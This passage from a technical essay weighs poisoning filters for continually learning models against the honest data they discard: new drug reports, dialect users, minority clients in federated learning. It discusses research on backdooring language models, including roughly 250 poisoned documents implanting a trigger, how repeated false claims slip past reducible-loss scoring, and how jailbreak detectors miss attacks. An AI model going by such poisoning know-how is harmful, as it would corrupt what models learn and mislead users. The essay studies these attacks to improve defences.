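The argument for rejecting surprising inputs is strongest when many of them are wrong. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) changed 10% of the labels in an image dataset at random. They found that a learner that picked the examples with the highest loss picked mostly those with false labels, and so trained mostly on errors that taught it nothing.

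They also tested the opposite strategy. They trained a second model, the reference model, on a holdout set kept apart from the main training data. At each step, they drew a large batch of examples, ranked them by a given rule, and trained the main model on the top tenth. One rule picked the examples with the highest loss under the main model. Another picked those with the lowest loss under the reference model, which amounts to a very strict sanitization filter. The table gives the final accuracy on four tasks.

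| Task | Highest loss under main model | Lowest loss under reference model | Random choice | Largest difference between the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of clothes from the web, with many wrong labels | 65% | 48% | 70% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | 90% | 60% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels changed | 28% | 62% | 85% | 91% |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 78% | 69% | 76% | 80% |

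Learning from the most surprising examples worked fairly well on clean data and very badly once some labels were wrong. Learning only from the examples that surprised the reference model least was worse than random choice on all four tasks, even those with wrong labels, because many of the selected examples taught the main model nothing new. A rule can therefore avoid nearly all the noise and still choose training data poorly. These figures overstate how much an ordinary filter would lose, since discarding only the most surprising 5% of inputs would lose much less than discarding 90%.

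### Scores for learnable novelty

The rule in the last column did best on every task. Mindermann and colleagues call its score the reducible holdout loss:

r(x) = L(x; main model) − L(x; reference model)

The first term is the surprise a learner looks for, and the second is the kind of anomaly score a filter uses. A high value means the example is hard for the main model but easy for a model trained on the holdout set.

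The formula is meant to find the example that would most improve the main model's predictions on the holdout set. Finding it directly would require training on every candidate and testing the result each time. By Bayes' rule, an example helps to predict the holdout data exactly as much as the holdout data helps to predict the example, so it is enough to compare the loss on the example with and without training on the holdout set. In practice, the reference model is trained only on the holdout set and can be small. On the clothing photos, a reference model with only 62% accuracy let the main model match the best accuracy of random selection in about one-fifteenth as many passes through the data. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the same idea to systems that learn by trial and error.

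Some invented numbers for the pharmacists' assistant show what this score can and cannot separate.

| Input | Loss, main model | Loss, reference model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine question | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Random characters | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A new dose limit that the holdout set also contains | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| A new dose limit, reported before it reaches the holdout set | 5 | 5 | 0 |
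| A false dose limit, repeated often enough to reach the holdout set | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Log-perplexity alone would rank the random characters highest. Their reducible loss is zero, because training the reference model on other random strings doesn't help it predict these. The same is true of typing errors if different people make different ones. A new dose limit is predictable once the reference model has been trained on other reports of it, so its reducible loss is high until the main model has learned it too.

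The case in the fourth row is a serious problem for continual learning. The first pharmacist's report of the new limit gets the same score as random typing, because nothing in the holdout set supports the report yet. Rare inputs also tend to score low, since the holdout set contains few similar examples. Mindermann and colleagues consider this an advantage when the goal is good average performance, but they warn that the method might neglect minority groups. They suggest training the reference model on a holdout set that represents those groups fairly.

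The false limit in the last row gets through because it is consistent. If an attacker sends two hundred messages that all give four grams as the maximum dose, a model that has seen some of them can predict the figure in the rest. The reference model learns it from the copies in the holdout set, and the other copies then score high enough to be selected for training. Mindermann and colleagues tested random and ambiguous labels, not deliberate poison, so their good results on noisy data are not evidence that the score protects against an attacker.

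An operator could keep poisoned data out of the holdout set by building it from older, trusted data. The reference model would then assign a high loss to the false limit, so the false limit's reducible loss would be low. But the model would assign just as high a loss to the true new limit. Telling the two apart would require a holdout set recent enough to contain the true limit and clean enough to exclude the false one, and choosing data for that set is the original filtering problem.

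Learning progress is a related score that needs no reference model. It measures how much the loss falls as the model trains:

progress = L(before training) − L(after training)

The second loss must be measured on new inputs of the same kind, because a large model can memorise a random string and then predict it perfectly. The model's loss on the next random string stays high, so training on noise yields no progress. Training on a new drug name yields a lot of progress, because the name recurs in later messages. Training on a backdoor trigger also yields progress, because the trigger always recurs with the response the attacker wants the model to learn.

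A model may even make more progress on poisoned data than on clean data. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) examined nine backdoor attacks and found that the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few passes through the data. The loss fell faster for stronger attacks, though some attacks slowed the fall somewhat. The connection between a trigger and its response is simpler than most of what a model has to learn, so a learner that favoured examples on which it made rapid progress would favour the poisoned ones.

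A defender could reverse the rule and treat unusually fast learning as a sign of poison. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* considers discarding examples whose loss is low early in training, but notes that some clean examples are also easy to learn, and that many more reach a low loss as training continues. In continual learning, a week of similar honest questions about one new drug might make the loss fall just as fast.

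## How often filters reject honest data when the world changes

A filter that mistakes some honest inputs for poison can still be worth running if the mistakes are few and the poison it stops is dangerous. The number of honest inputs it discards for each poisoned one depends on how often it rejects honest inputs and how often it misses poisoned ones, and even more on how rare poison is.

### Honest inputs lost per poisoned input caught

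Suppose that one input in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 inputs, it rejects about 100 honest ones and catches 0.9 poisoned ones on average, so it discards about 111 honest inputs for each poisoned one. In general, the ratio is

f · (1 − π) / (d · π)

where π is the share of inputs that are poisoned, f the false-positive rate and d the detection rate.

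| Share of inputs that are poisoned | Honest inputs rejected per poisoned input caught |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 11,100 |

Better detection hardly changes this. With one poisoned input in 10,000, a filter that caught all the poison would still discard 100 honest inputs for each poisoned one. Lowering the original filter's false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce this to 11. Someone reviewing the original filter's rejections by hand would find poison in fewer than one in a hundred, and might well stop looking carefully.

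### How rare poison is

There seems to be no published poison rate for a deployed model that learns from its users, but more is known about how much poison an attack needs. The experiment with 250 malicious documents mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

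An attack therefore needs a smaller share of poison as the dataset grows. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further and is closer to continual learning. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

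If 0.00016% of the training tokens were poisoned, the filter in the example would discard about 6,900 honest tokens for each poisoned token it caught. It could still be worth using, because it would reduce 250 poisoned documents to about 25, well below the 100 that failed, while removing 2.6 billion of the 260 billion training tokens. A developer with plenty of web text can do without that 1%, provided that the discarded part resembles the rest. In continual learning it may not, because the filter may discard text about this week's news.

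Anthropic notes that the experiment used a simple, low-stakes backdoor, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training may also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a different one, which made the model switch from English to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued training on clean data. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training set, but they had only three cases to compare, so they did not try to explain why.

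In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the output of tools that opponents of AI have put online. They searched six monthly crawls from 2026 in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much training text, and found 564 distinct documents from three known sources. Of these, 14 came from a service designed to poison models. The rest came from crawler traps, which are mazes of generated pages meant mainly to waste a crawler's time. Among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released training dataset, they found one page from a trap. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of honest documents would discard about 4.4 million of them for a 90% chance of removing that page.

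These counts are minimums because they cover only sources that people had disclosed on Reddit, and a serious attacker is unlikely to announce a campaign there. They are also weak evidence about small services. If a clinic's assistant learns from 200 messages a week and a resentful employee sends two bad ones, the poison rate is 1 in 100, and the filter seems quite reasonable.

### When the scores of honest inputs move

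A false-positive rate of 1% applies to the data on which the operator set the threshold. If the scores of honest inputs follow a normal distribution, that threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. When the mean then rises by δ standard deviations, the false-positive rate becomes

f(δ) = 1 − Φ(2.33 − δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The last column of the table again assumes one poisoned input in 10,000 and a detection rate of 90%.

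| Rise in honest scores, in standard deviations | False-positive rate | Honest inputs rejected per poisoned input caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 111 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | about 380 |
| 1 | 9.2% | about 1,030 |
| 2 | 37% | about 4,100 |
| 3 | 75% | about 8,300 |

The false-positive rate climbs quickly because the threshold starts in the thin tail of the distribution, and each further shift in the mean moves a thicker part of the distribution past the threshold. The rate also rises if the mean stays the same but honest users become more varied. If the standard deviation doubles, the rate rises from 1% to 12%. Real scores are seldom exactly normal, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the effect.

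### Why the average rate understates the loss

Usually only some inputs change. If q is the share of honest inputs with new content, the overall false-positive rate is

f = (1 − q) · f_old + q · f_new

Suppose that 2% of honest messages to the pharmacists' assistant concern new drugs, and that their scores are two standard deviations higher than usual. The filter rejects 37% of the messages about new drugs and 1% of the others, or 1.7% of honest messages overall. An operator monitoring the overall rate would probably ignore a rise from 1% to 1.7%, even though the model is losing more than a third of the new material. Messages about new drugs make up 43% of the honest messages that the filter rejects.

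If the familiar messages teach the model almost nothing, the share of useful learning that the filter prevents is much closer to 37% than to 1.7%. The average gives the same weight to rejecting a pharmacist's thousandth routine question as to rejecting the first report of a changed dose limit.

The effect of losing 37% of messages depends on how the rejections are spread. If 200 pharmacists ask about the same new drug and the filter rejects 37% of their messages roughly at random, the model still receives about 126 and can learn the name. Even with only five messages, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.7%. But if the drug's name raises the score, the filter tends to accept or reject the messages together. It could accept every message about one new drug and reject every message about another, with the same average rejection rate.

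### Measured rates on real users' prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured a shift of this kind using detectors of jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a chat model give answers it would otherwise refuse. These detectors normally guard a model's replies, but an operator could also use their scores to decide what enters training. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, scored above it. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts that real users typed, taken from ToxicChat and WildChat.

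One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation in the model with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts. Across four language models, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts. A filter based on perplexity flagged between 12% and 17% of the harmless prompts in both ToxicChat and WildChat. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than the intended 5% of harmless prompts.

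Next, Tehabsim and colleagues set new thresholds using real users' prompts. This brought the false-positive rates back to roughly 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The table gives the results for Llama 2, with detection averaged over twelve families of attack.

| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, old threshold | Detection, old threshold | Detection, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
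| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear classifier on internal activations | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe, which compares gradients | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect, which inspects hidden states | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Some of MTK's detections with the old threshold came from flagging almost a quarter of everything. This problem may have arisen partly because MTK and the linear classifier had used other Dolly prompts as examples of normal text, and so gave Dolly prompts especially low scores. An operator who sets a threshold on the same kind of data that defines "normal" could easily make the same mistake. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the problem, since equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK better thresholds. A few obviously suspicious prompts in WildChat don't explain it either, because removing them changed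 little.

The base-rate example also assumed an optimistic detection rate. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, none of the detectors that look inside the model averaged more than 41.6% detection. At 41.6%, a filter that actually rejected 1% of honest inputs would discard about 240 of them for each poisoned input it caught, instead of 111. Detection can also depend heavily on the exact threshold. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one family of attacks when its false-positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%.

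To set a new threshold on recent traffic, an operator needs recent inputs known to be honest. Mistakes in choosing them can make a detector much less effective, at least if it learns from that set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested an image detector that relied on 100 trusted images. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned images when the trusted set was clean, but 3.11% when the set contained one poisoned image.

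### Moving thresholds and moving models

In some cases, a filter may need only a new threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for systems in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. An active trigger lowers the acceptance rate. But the normal rate also differs between kinds of text, because the two models agree more often on structured tasks than on open-ended summaries, which have many plausible continuations. A threshold that suits one kind of text can therefore be badly wrong for another. On average, triggered inputs scored far below the normal range in all four kinds tested, so an operator could set a separate threshold for each kind and keep most of the detector's value. Summaries were the hardest case because their normal scores varied most.

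That works if the operator recognises the kind of text and has enough clean examples of it. On the day a new drug comes out, there may be none.

The scores can also move when honest users haven't changed, because in continual learning the model that produces them may itself be changing. A threshold of 2.5 may then mean something different after each update. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) addresses this problem in security software, where teams constantly retrain detectors to keep up with new threats. Its method converts each new detector's raw scores so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. On one test set, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the intended one for rates between 10% and 0.1%, so an intended 1% would have been between 0.977% and 1.023%. However, Berlin assumes that harmless data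 stays comparatively stable while attacks change quickly, and a model that learns from its users may well face the opposite.

Formal guarantees usually assume that the distribution of harmless data stays the same. *MEMSAD* (2026) proposes a detector for poisoned entries in an agent's stored memory. In a test on 1,000 harmless entries, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate was 0 to 0.4%. Its guarantee holds only if harmless entries come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover the first message about a new drug. Evaluations can make the same assumption. *USAD* (2026), which presents a test for maliciously altered images, measures false alarms by splitting one image collection in half and comparing samples from each half. This measures how often the test gives a false alarm by chance when nothing has changed, so examining harmless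 shift required a separate experiment.

A shift can also be easy to detect but barely affect accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables of data. On four datasets, including one on bank marketing and one on hospital readmissions of people with diabetes, any loss of accuracy after the shift was below the study's cut-off of 4.84 percentage points. Yet all five standard shift detectors scored at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A filter built on one of these detectors could reject much of the new data even though the model still handled it about as well as before. The model might lose little learning at first, since it had little to correct, but rejecting the data would give the operator no protection.

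### Filtering updates during a conversation

The detector that Feng and colleagues ran on every adapter update flagged about 80% of both the attack sessions and the benign ones at its published threshold. With false positives limited to 2%, it flagged no sessions of either kind. The benign sessions were the first twelve queries from real WildChat conversations, so they represent ordinary use fairly well.

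For each update, the detector measures how much the perplexity of 100 fixed harmful replies falls, then divides the average fall by the standard deviation. A high score means the replies became consistently more probable. But the attacks mostly made the model more willing to answer the particular request at the end of the session, and this had little consistent effect on the fixed replies.

Checking every update gives the detector many chances to flag an ordinary session by mistake. The detector used the highest score from eleven updates. If an ordinary update had a 14% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the chances were independent, 81% of ordinary sessions would exceed it at least once. Real updates within a conversation are not independent, but the calculation shows how an error rate that is tolerable for one update can become too high for a user over a whole session.

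With flags limited to 5% of the calibration sessions, the detector flagged 6 of 50 new attack sessions (12%) and 5 of 200 new benign ones (2.5%). This is better than chance, although the samples are small. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, the operator would still discard about 2,100 benign sessions for each attack caught.

The classifier that screened queries caught all 100 attacks, on average at about the seventh of the twelve queries, but Feng and colleagues don't report how many benign sessions it flagged. The detection rate is hard to interpret without that figure, since a screen that flagged every session would also catch every attack. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If the screen wrongly flagged 1% of harmless queries independently, it would interrupt about 10% of harmless sessions in which it checked eleven queries.

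The same work has a little indirect evidence on such classifiers. To choose a judge for their experiments, Feng and colleagues tested three other safety classifiers on 200 replies that people had already labelled. The classifiers wrongly marked 20, 26 and 20 of the replies as harmful. These were replies to deliberately harmful requests, though, and were probably much harder to judge than ordinary questions from pharmacists.

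### Rejecting honest specialist text

Web-scale training pipelines also discard inputs that look wrong, although their designers cared mainly about quality. Zhang and colleagues ran honest and poisoned text through several public pipelines. The poison came from the service described earlier, which generates code and documentation with deliberate errors. In a sample they checked by hand, 68% of the documents contained at least one defect, such as broken logic or an invented fact.

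FineWeb's rules kept 13% of the poisoned text but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation from seven open-source projects. The rules of another dataset, C4, kept about half of each. Most of the poisoned text that the pipelines removed broke a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. Genuine documentation broke this rule even more often, presumably because it is full of numbers and symbols. For teaching a model about new software, FineWeb's rules are worse than no filter, since they remove nearly all the genuine documentation but a smaller share of the poisoned text.

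A filtering pipeline for source code kept 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, and the share of defective documents fell only from 66.5% to 65.2%. A perplexity filter would not have helped with the text either. The poisoned text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb's documents, so a filter that rejected high-perplexity documents would have tended to discard the real ones first.

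*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small difference for web pages with comment sections. About 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed a set of filters, compared with 5.5% of pages whose comments the researchers had replaced with text an attacker might post. The filters rejected more than 90% of both groups, so a high rejection rate alone did not show that they could detect poison.

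### Filters that always remove a fixed share

Some filters reject honest data even if nobody is attacking and nothing has changed, because their rule says how much to remove. Tehabsim and colleagues define a threshold as a quantile:

τ = Q₁₋α{s(x) : x in C}

Here s(x) is the score of input x, C is a set of honest inputs, α is the intended false-positive rate, and Q₁₋α is the score below which a share 1 − α of the set falls. If C is a fixed calibration set, the number of rejections can vary from week to week, and a clean week of low-scoring inputs may produce none. If the operator instead recomputes the threshold τ from each incoming batch, the filter always removes a share of about α. Koh and colleagues' defender worked this way, discarding the most anomalous 5% of each class.

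With a quota ρ, the false-positive rate follows directly from the poison rate and the detection rate:

f = (ρ − d · π) / (1 − π)

A filter with a 5% quota rejects 5% of honest inputs when there is no poison. If one input in 10,000 is poisoned, it rejects 4.99% of honest inputs, even if it catches all the poison. If 3% of inputs are poisoned and it catches every one, it still rejects 2.1% of honest inputs. If 8% of inputs are poisoned, the quota is too small, and at least three-eighths of the poison gets through.

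A quota has one advantage under shift. If all honest scores rise together, a fixed threshold may reject a third of the users' messages, while a quota of 1% still rejects 1%. But if only some messages change, the quota hides the problem from the operator, because the overall rejection rate stays at 1%. Suppose again that 2% of messages concern new drugs and score two standard deviations higher than the others. A filter that rejects exactly 1% of all messages then rejects about 27% of those about new drugs and less than 0.5% of the rest.

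The losses also accumulate if an operator keeps old data and filters it again before each round of training. With a quota of 5%, only 60% of the original data remains after ten rounds. Each round removes the most unusual of the remaining data, so the data becomes steadily more uniform even if it was clean at the start.

A quota can instead set how much data to keep. Zeng and colleagues wanted a small clean subset for other defences to use, so they kept only the items with the lowest outlier scores in each class. This can be sensible for that purpose, because a defence may need less than 1% of the data as a trusted set. But if the same rule decided what a model learns, it would exclude nearly everything new. It also didn't reliably produce clean data, since several of the existing scoring methods chose subsets with more poison than a random selection would have contained.

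Statistical tests on whole batches also reject some honest data by chance, at a rate set by their significance level. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, test whether a new batch could have come from the same distribution as trusted data, and discard it if that looks too unlikely. At the 1% level, one honest batch in a hundred fails even when nothing has changed. The researchers acknowledge that sanitizing "necessarily decreases" a system's ability to learn. This is true of their test but slightly too strong as a general claim, since a filter that removed only poison would not reduce learning.

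When honest data does change, such tests reject it more often as the batches grow. Suppose a test compares the average score of a new batch with that of an equally large trusted batch, and honest scores have risen by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 50 inputs in each batch, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the test would reject the new batch about 2% of the time. With 10,000 in each, it would almost always reject the new batch, and the model would lose 10,000 honest inputs because of a shift that would barely affect a filter that checks one input at a time.

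## Minority users whose ordinary data looks anomalous

An operator can handle many changes over time by updating the reference set. This helps much less when a group's data always differs from everyone else's, because the majority will supply most of the new reference set too. The clinic whose staff write in a rare dialect has this problem, even though most of its messages are routine questions.

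### How the majority determines what is normal

Suppose that a filter measures one number for each of 1,000 honest users. The numbers of 950 users are centred on 0 and those of the other 50 on 3, and within each group they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The filter computes the mean and standard deviation of all 1,000 and rejects anyone more than two standard deviations from the mean:

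mean = 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 3 = 0.15

variance = 1 + 0.95 · 0.05 · 3² = 1.43, so the standard deviation is 1.19

The filter therefore accepts numbers between −2.24 and 2.54, a range that excludes the centre of the minority, at 3. It rejects 1.8% of the majority and 68% of the minority, or about 17 and 34 users. The minority makes up a twentieth of the users but accounts for two-thirds of the rejections. The overall rejection rate is 5.1%, so an operator who knows that a two-standard-deviation rule usually rejects about 5% would see nothing wrong.

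The smaller the minority, the worse it does.

| Minority's share of users | Majority rejected | Minority rejected | All users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 81% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 68% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 23% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

A larger group shifts the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation, which widens the accepted range. A group with 1% of the users has very little effect on either.

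Some filters instead score users by density, meaning how many other users are nearby. In the example with 50 minority users, the density at the centre of the minority equals the density at −2.35, on the other side of the majority, where fewer than 1% of majority users are further out. These filters would therefore score the most typical minority user as about as anomalous as some of the most unusual majority users.

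Something similar can happen with text. The pharmacist's twelve-token question about an old drug scored 1.39. Suppose someone at the clinic asks the same question in dialect, and the model gives five of the tokens a probability of one in a hundred instead of one in four. The score rises to 2.73, which is above the threshold of 2.5 and almost as high as the score for the new-drug question. The dialect raises the scores of nearly all the clinic's messages, whereas a new drug raises only the scores of messages that mention it. If the clinic is the first to notice a side effect, the filter may discard its report because of the staff's spelling.

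### Robust aggregation with no attackers

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how far robust aggregation can suppress honest updates. They used 20 clients and no attackers to train a model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they had altered so that each digit was rarer than the one before. In one version every client had a similar mixture of digits, and in the other the mixture varied between clients.

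They compared plain averaging with three robust rules. Krum uses only the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. The coordinate median takes the median of each weight separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Rule | Accuracy, similar clients | Accuracy, differing clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.75% |
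| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |

All four rules worked well when the clients were similar. When the clients differed, averaging lost almost no accuracy, while the robust rules lost between 8 and 17 percentage points. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the remaining accuracy corresponds to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits. Such a model can still reach 80% or 90% accuracy because rare digits hardly affect the average. For example, if each digit were half as common as the one before, a model that recognised the first three and got the other seven wrong would still score about 88%.

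To see why, suppose that 11 clients send −1 for a single weight and 10 send +1. The mean is about −0.05, which is a fair compromise, but the median is −1, and Krum would also choose −1. The ten clients have no influence on the result even though they are nearly half of the total. Computing each update from more data doesn't solve this, because it only reduces differences due to chance, and these clients' updates differ because their data does. Robustness doesn't always do this much harm, though. A fifth rule, which shortens long updates instead of ignoring them, scored 98.8% in both versions.

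In a smaller experiment, Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, trained a model to compute the logical OR of two binary inputs. Five clients had the same kind of data, and only the sixth had examples of one particular input. With plain averaging, the model got every input right. With either Krum or the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging, it scored 100% on the five clients' data but 50% on the sixth client's, for an average accuracy of 92%.

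Both rules removed one client even though there were no attackers. Rance and Svoboda consider this realistic because an operator won't know how many attackers there are. They built their example as an extreme case to isolate the effect. When they divided census records among clients at random, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data grew by a median of only 1.95 percentage points under the trimmed mean and 0.53 under Krum.

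### Counting the rejected updates of minority clients

These experiments measure the finished model, so they show the result of exclusion but not how often it happened. Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair Detection of Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning on Non-i.i.d. Data*, counted the rejections directly. They used three public datasets and treated one group in each as the minority:

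- Adult Income, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The minority was Black people.
- A dataset of Olympic athletes, where the model predicts whether someone is tall. The minority was men from South and South-East Asia.
- Bank Marketing, where the model predicts whether a customer will open a term deposit. The minority was divorced people.

Each client held records from only one group. One attacker held minority records, some with false labels. The standard filter averaged all the updates, measured each one's distance from that average, and discarded those whose distance was outside the usual range.

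Over 100 rounds of training, this filter discarded 183 honest minority updates on Adult Income, 385 on the athletes and 271 on Bank Marketing. If every client sent an update in every round, those were 9.6%, 13.3% and 14.3% of all honest minority updates. The single attacker could have sent at most 100 updates, so on each dataset the filter discarded more honest minority updates than there were malicious updates.

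The majority lost many updates as well. Singh and colleagues report that, with the standard filter, the share of honest updates rejected differed between the two groups by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points in eight of nine settings. (The ninth figure is 23.8 points, which may be a misprint.) The other eight gaps are much smaller than the one in the example with 950 and 50 users, probably because minority clients were 38% of clients on two datasets and 32% on the third, so they had a lot of influence on the average. The gap could be much wider in a service where they are 1% of clients, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

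### Clients whom the model already serves badly

A filter can also single out a group through the size of its updates, which tend to be larger where the model makes larger errors. Some federated systems enlarge these updates further on purpose, to make the model work about equally well for every client. In one common scheme, called q-fair federated learning, a client sends

u = F^q · Δ

where Δ is its ordinary update, F is the model's current loss on its data, and q sets how much extra weight badly served clients receive. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 2 sends an update four times as long as one with a loss of 0.5, if their ordinary updates are equally long.

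Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *H-nobs*, point out that the server cannot tell whether a large update comes from an attacker or from a client that the fairness rule has favoured. Their method still discards the largest updates and averages the rest. They chose it because they could prove that training still converges when clients' data differs. They accept that it will discard some of the updates the fairness rule was meant to promote.

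In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many honest updates filters reject, focusing on the 20% with the highest loss. In each round, ten honest clients and four attackers sent updates, and each filter could reject four. The researchers tested seven kinds of attack and compared H-nobs with their own filter, also called FUSE, which checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of updates computed on a small set of trusted, labelled examples.

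| Data | High-loss honest updates rejected by H-nobs (worst attack) | Attackers rejected by H-nobs | High-loss honest updates rejected by FUSE (worst attack) | Attackers rejected by FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 35% (91%) | 63% | 0.2% (1%) | 99% |
| MNIST digits | 36% (92%) | 61% | 1.7% (5.7%) | 96% |
| EMNIST letters and digits | 24% (70%) | 66% | 0% (0%) | 99.8% |
| AGNews articles | 22% (80%) | 69% | 9.7% (68%) | 86% |

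H-nobs was especially likely to reject honest clients with high loss, the ones the model served worst. On CIFAR-10, it caught about 2.5 of the four attackers per round. If it used all four rejections, the other 1.5 fell on the ten honest clients, a rate of about 15%, but the rate for high-loss honest clients was 35%. Another filter in the comparison, BOBA, rejected at most 5.6% of high-loss honest updates, partly because it rejected few updates of any kind. It caught only 14% to 37% of the attackers.

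FUSE did far better on images than on text. On AGNews it caught every attacker under six of the attacks and none under the seventh, which makes small but consistent changes. Under that attack, all four clients it rejected in each round were honest. It rejected 68% of the high-loss clients, compared with the 40% expected from a random choice, so its mistakes fell disproportionately on them.

Like the quotas described earlier, a fixed number of rejections makes the filter reject honest clients when there are fewer attackers than expected. In a test on MNIST, Sun and colleagues kept the number of rejections at four while reducing the number of attackers from four to none. The model's accuracy barely changed, but in the worst case, the share of the honest clients' fairness weight that survived the filter fell from 84% to 61%.

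Sun and colleagues made clients differ by giving them different mixtures of classes, such as more sports articles and fewer business ones, so their high-loss clients are not equivalent to a social minority. Their AGNews figures show that a filter can reject honest text because its mixture of topics is unusual, but they don't measure the filter's error rate on dialect or on text by people writing in a second language.

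To measure such a rate in its own system, an operator would need to know which group each rejected client belonged to. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* why this is difficult. The server has little information about how sensitive attributes such as race or gender are distributed across clients, because the data stays on their devices. One client, such as a hospital, may also hold data on several groups, so even a complete record of rejected clients would not show which patients the model had failed to learn from.

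### Why a rejected group stays anomalous

As with the new drug's name, a little training would make the clinic's dialect familiar enough to pass the filter. Raising the probability of each of the five dialect tokens from 1 in 100 to 1 in 57 would lower the question's score to just below 2.5. But the filter rejects the messages that could teach the model the dialect, so the clinic's messages score just as high the next month.

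The clinic can escape this loop if some of its messages are closer to standard usage. A question with four dialect tokens instead of five scores 2.46, which is just low enough to pass. After training on a few of these, a model may assign the same tokens higher probability elsewhere, and messages in stronger dialect may then pass too. This works only if the filter scores messages with the live model, since a frozen copy's scores would never improve.

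Recomputing the reference set from accepted data alone can make things worse. In the example with 950 and 50 users, the 16 minority users who pass the filter are the ones most like the majority. They average 1.9, while the whole minority group averages 3. Suppose the operator calculates a new mean and standard deviation from everyone who passed, applies the same rule to 1,000 new users of the same kind, and repeats this every month.

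| Month | Majority rejected | Minority rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 68% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 85% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 89% |
| Eventually | about 14% | about 94% |

As with repeated filtering by quota, the accepted data becomes more uniform each time. It loses some of the majority's unusual data and almost all of the minority's. An operator could avoid this problem by adding a random sample of rejected inputs to the reference set, but any poison in that sample would then help define what is normal.

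In federated learning, rejection can reinforce itself through the loss. A client whose updates the server rejects keeps a high loss, so its next update is likely to be large, and a filter that discards large updates will probably reject it again. Reweighting uncommon updates won't help if the filter acts first because, as Rance and Svoboda note about their OR experiment, the aggregation rule has already removed the data.

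When they trained on CIFAR-10 with an attacker present, Krum ranked the attacker as least trustworthy throughout. It also consistently ranked some honest clients below others, even though the researchers had distributed the images at random. Those clients may have had slightly unusual images from the start, so this doesn't prove that earlier rejections caused later ones. But the same honest clients are at the greatest risk of rejection in every round, which is worse than spreading an equal number of rejections over everybody. Karimireddy and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that a rule has to choose honest clients and choose each of them about equally often.

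### Judging users against their own group

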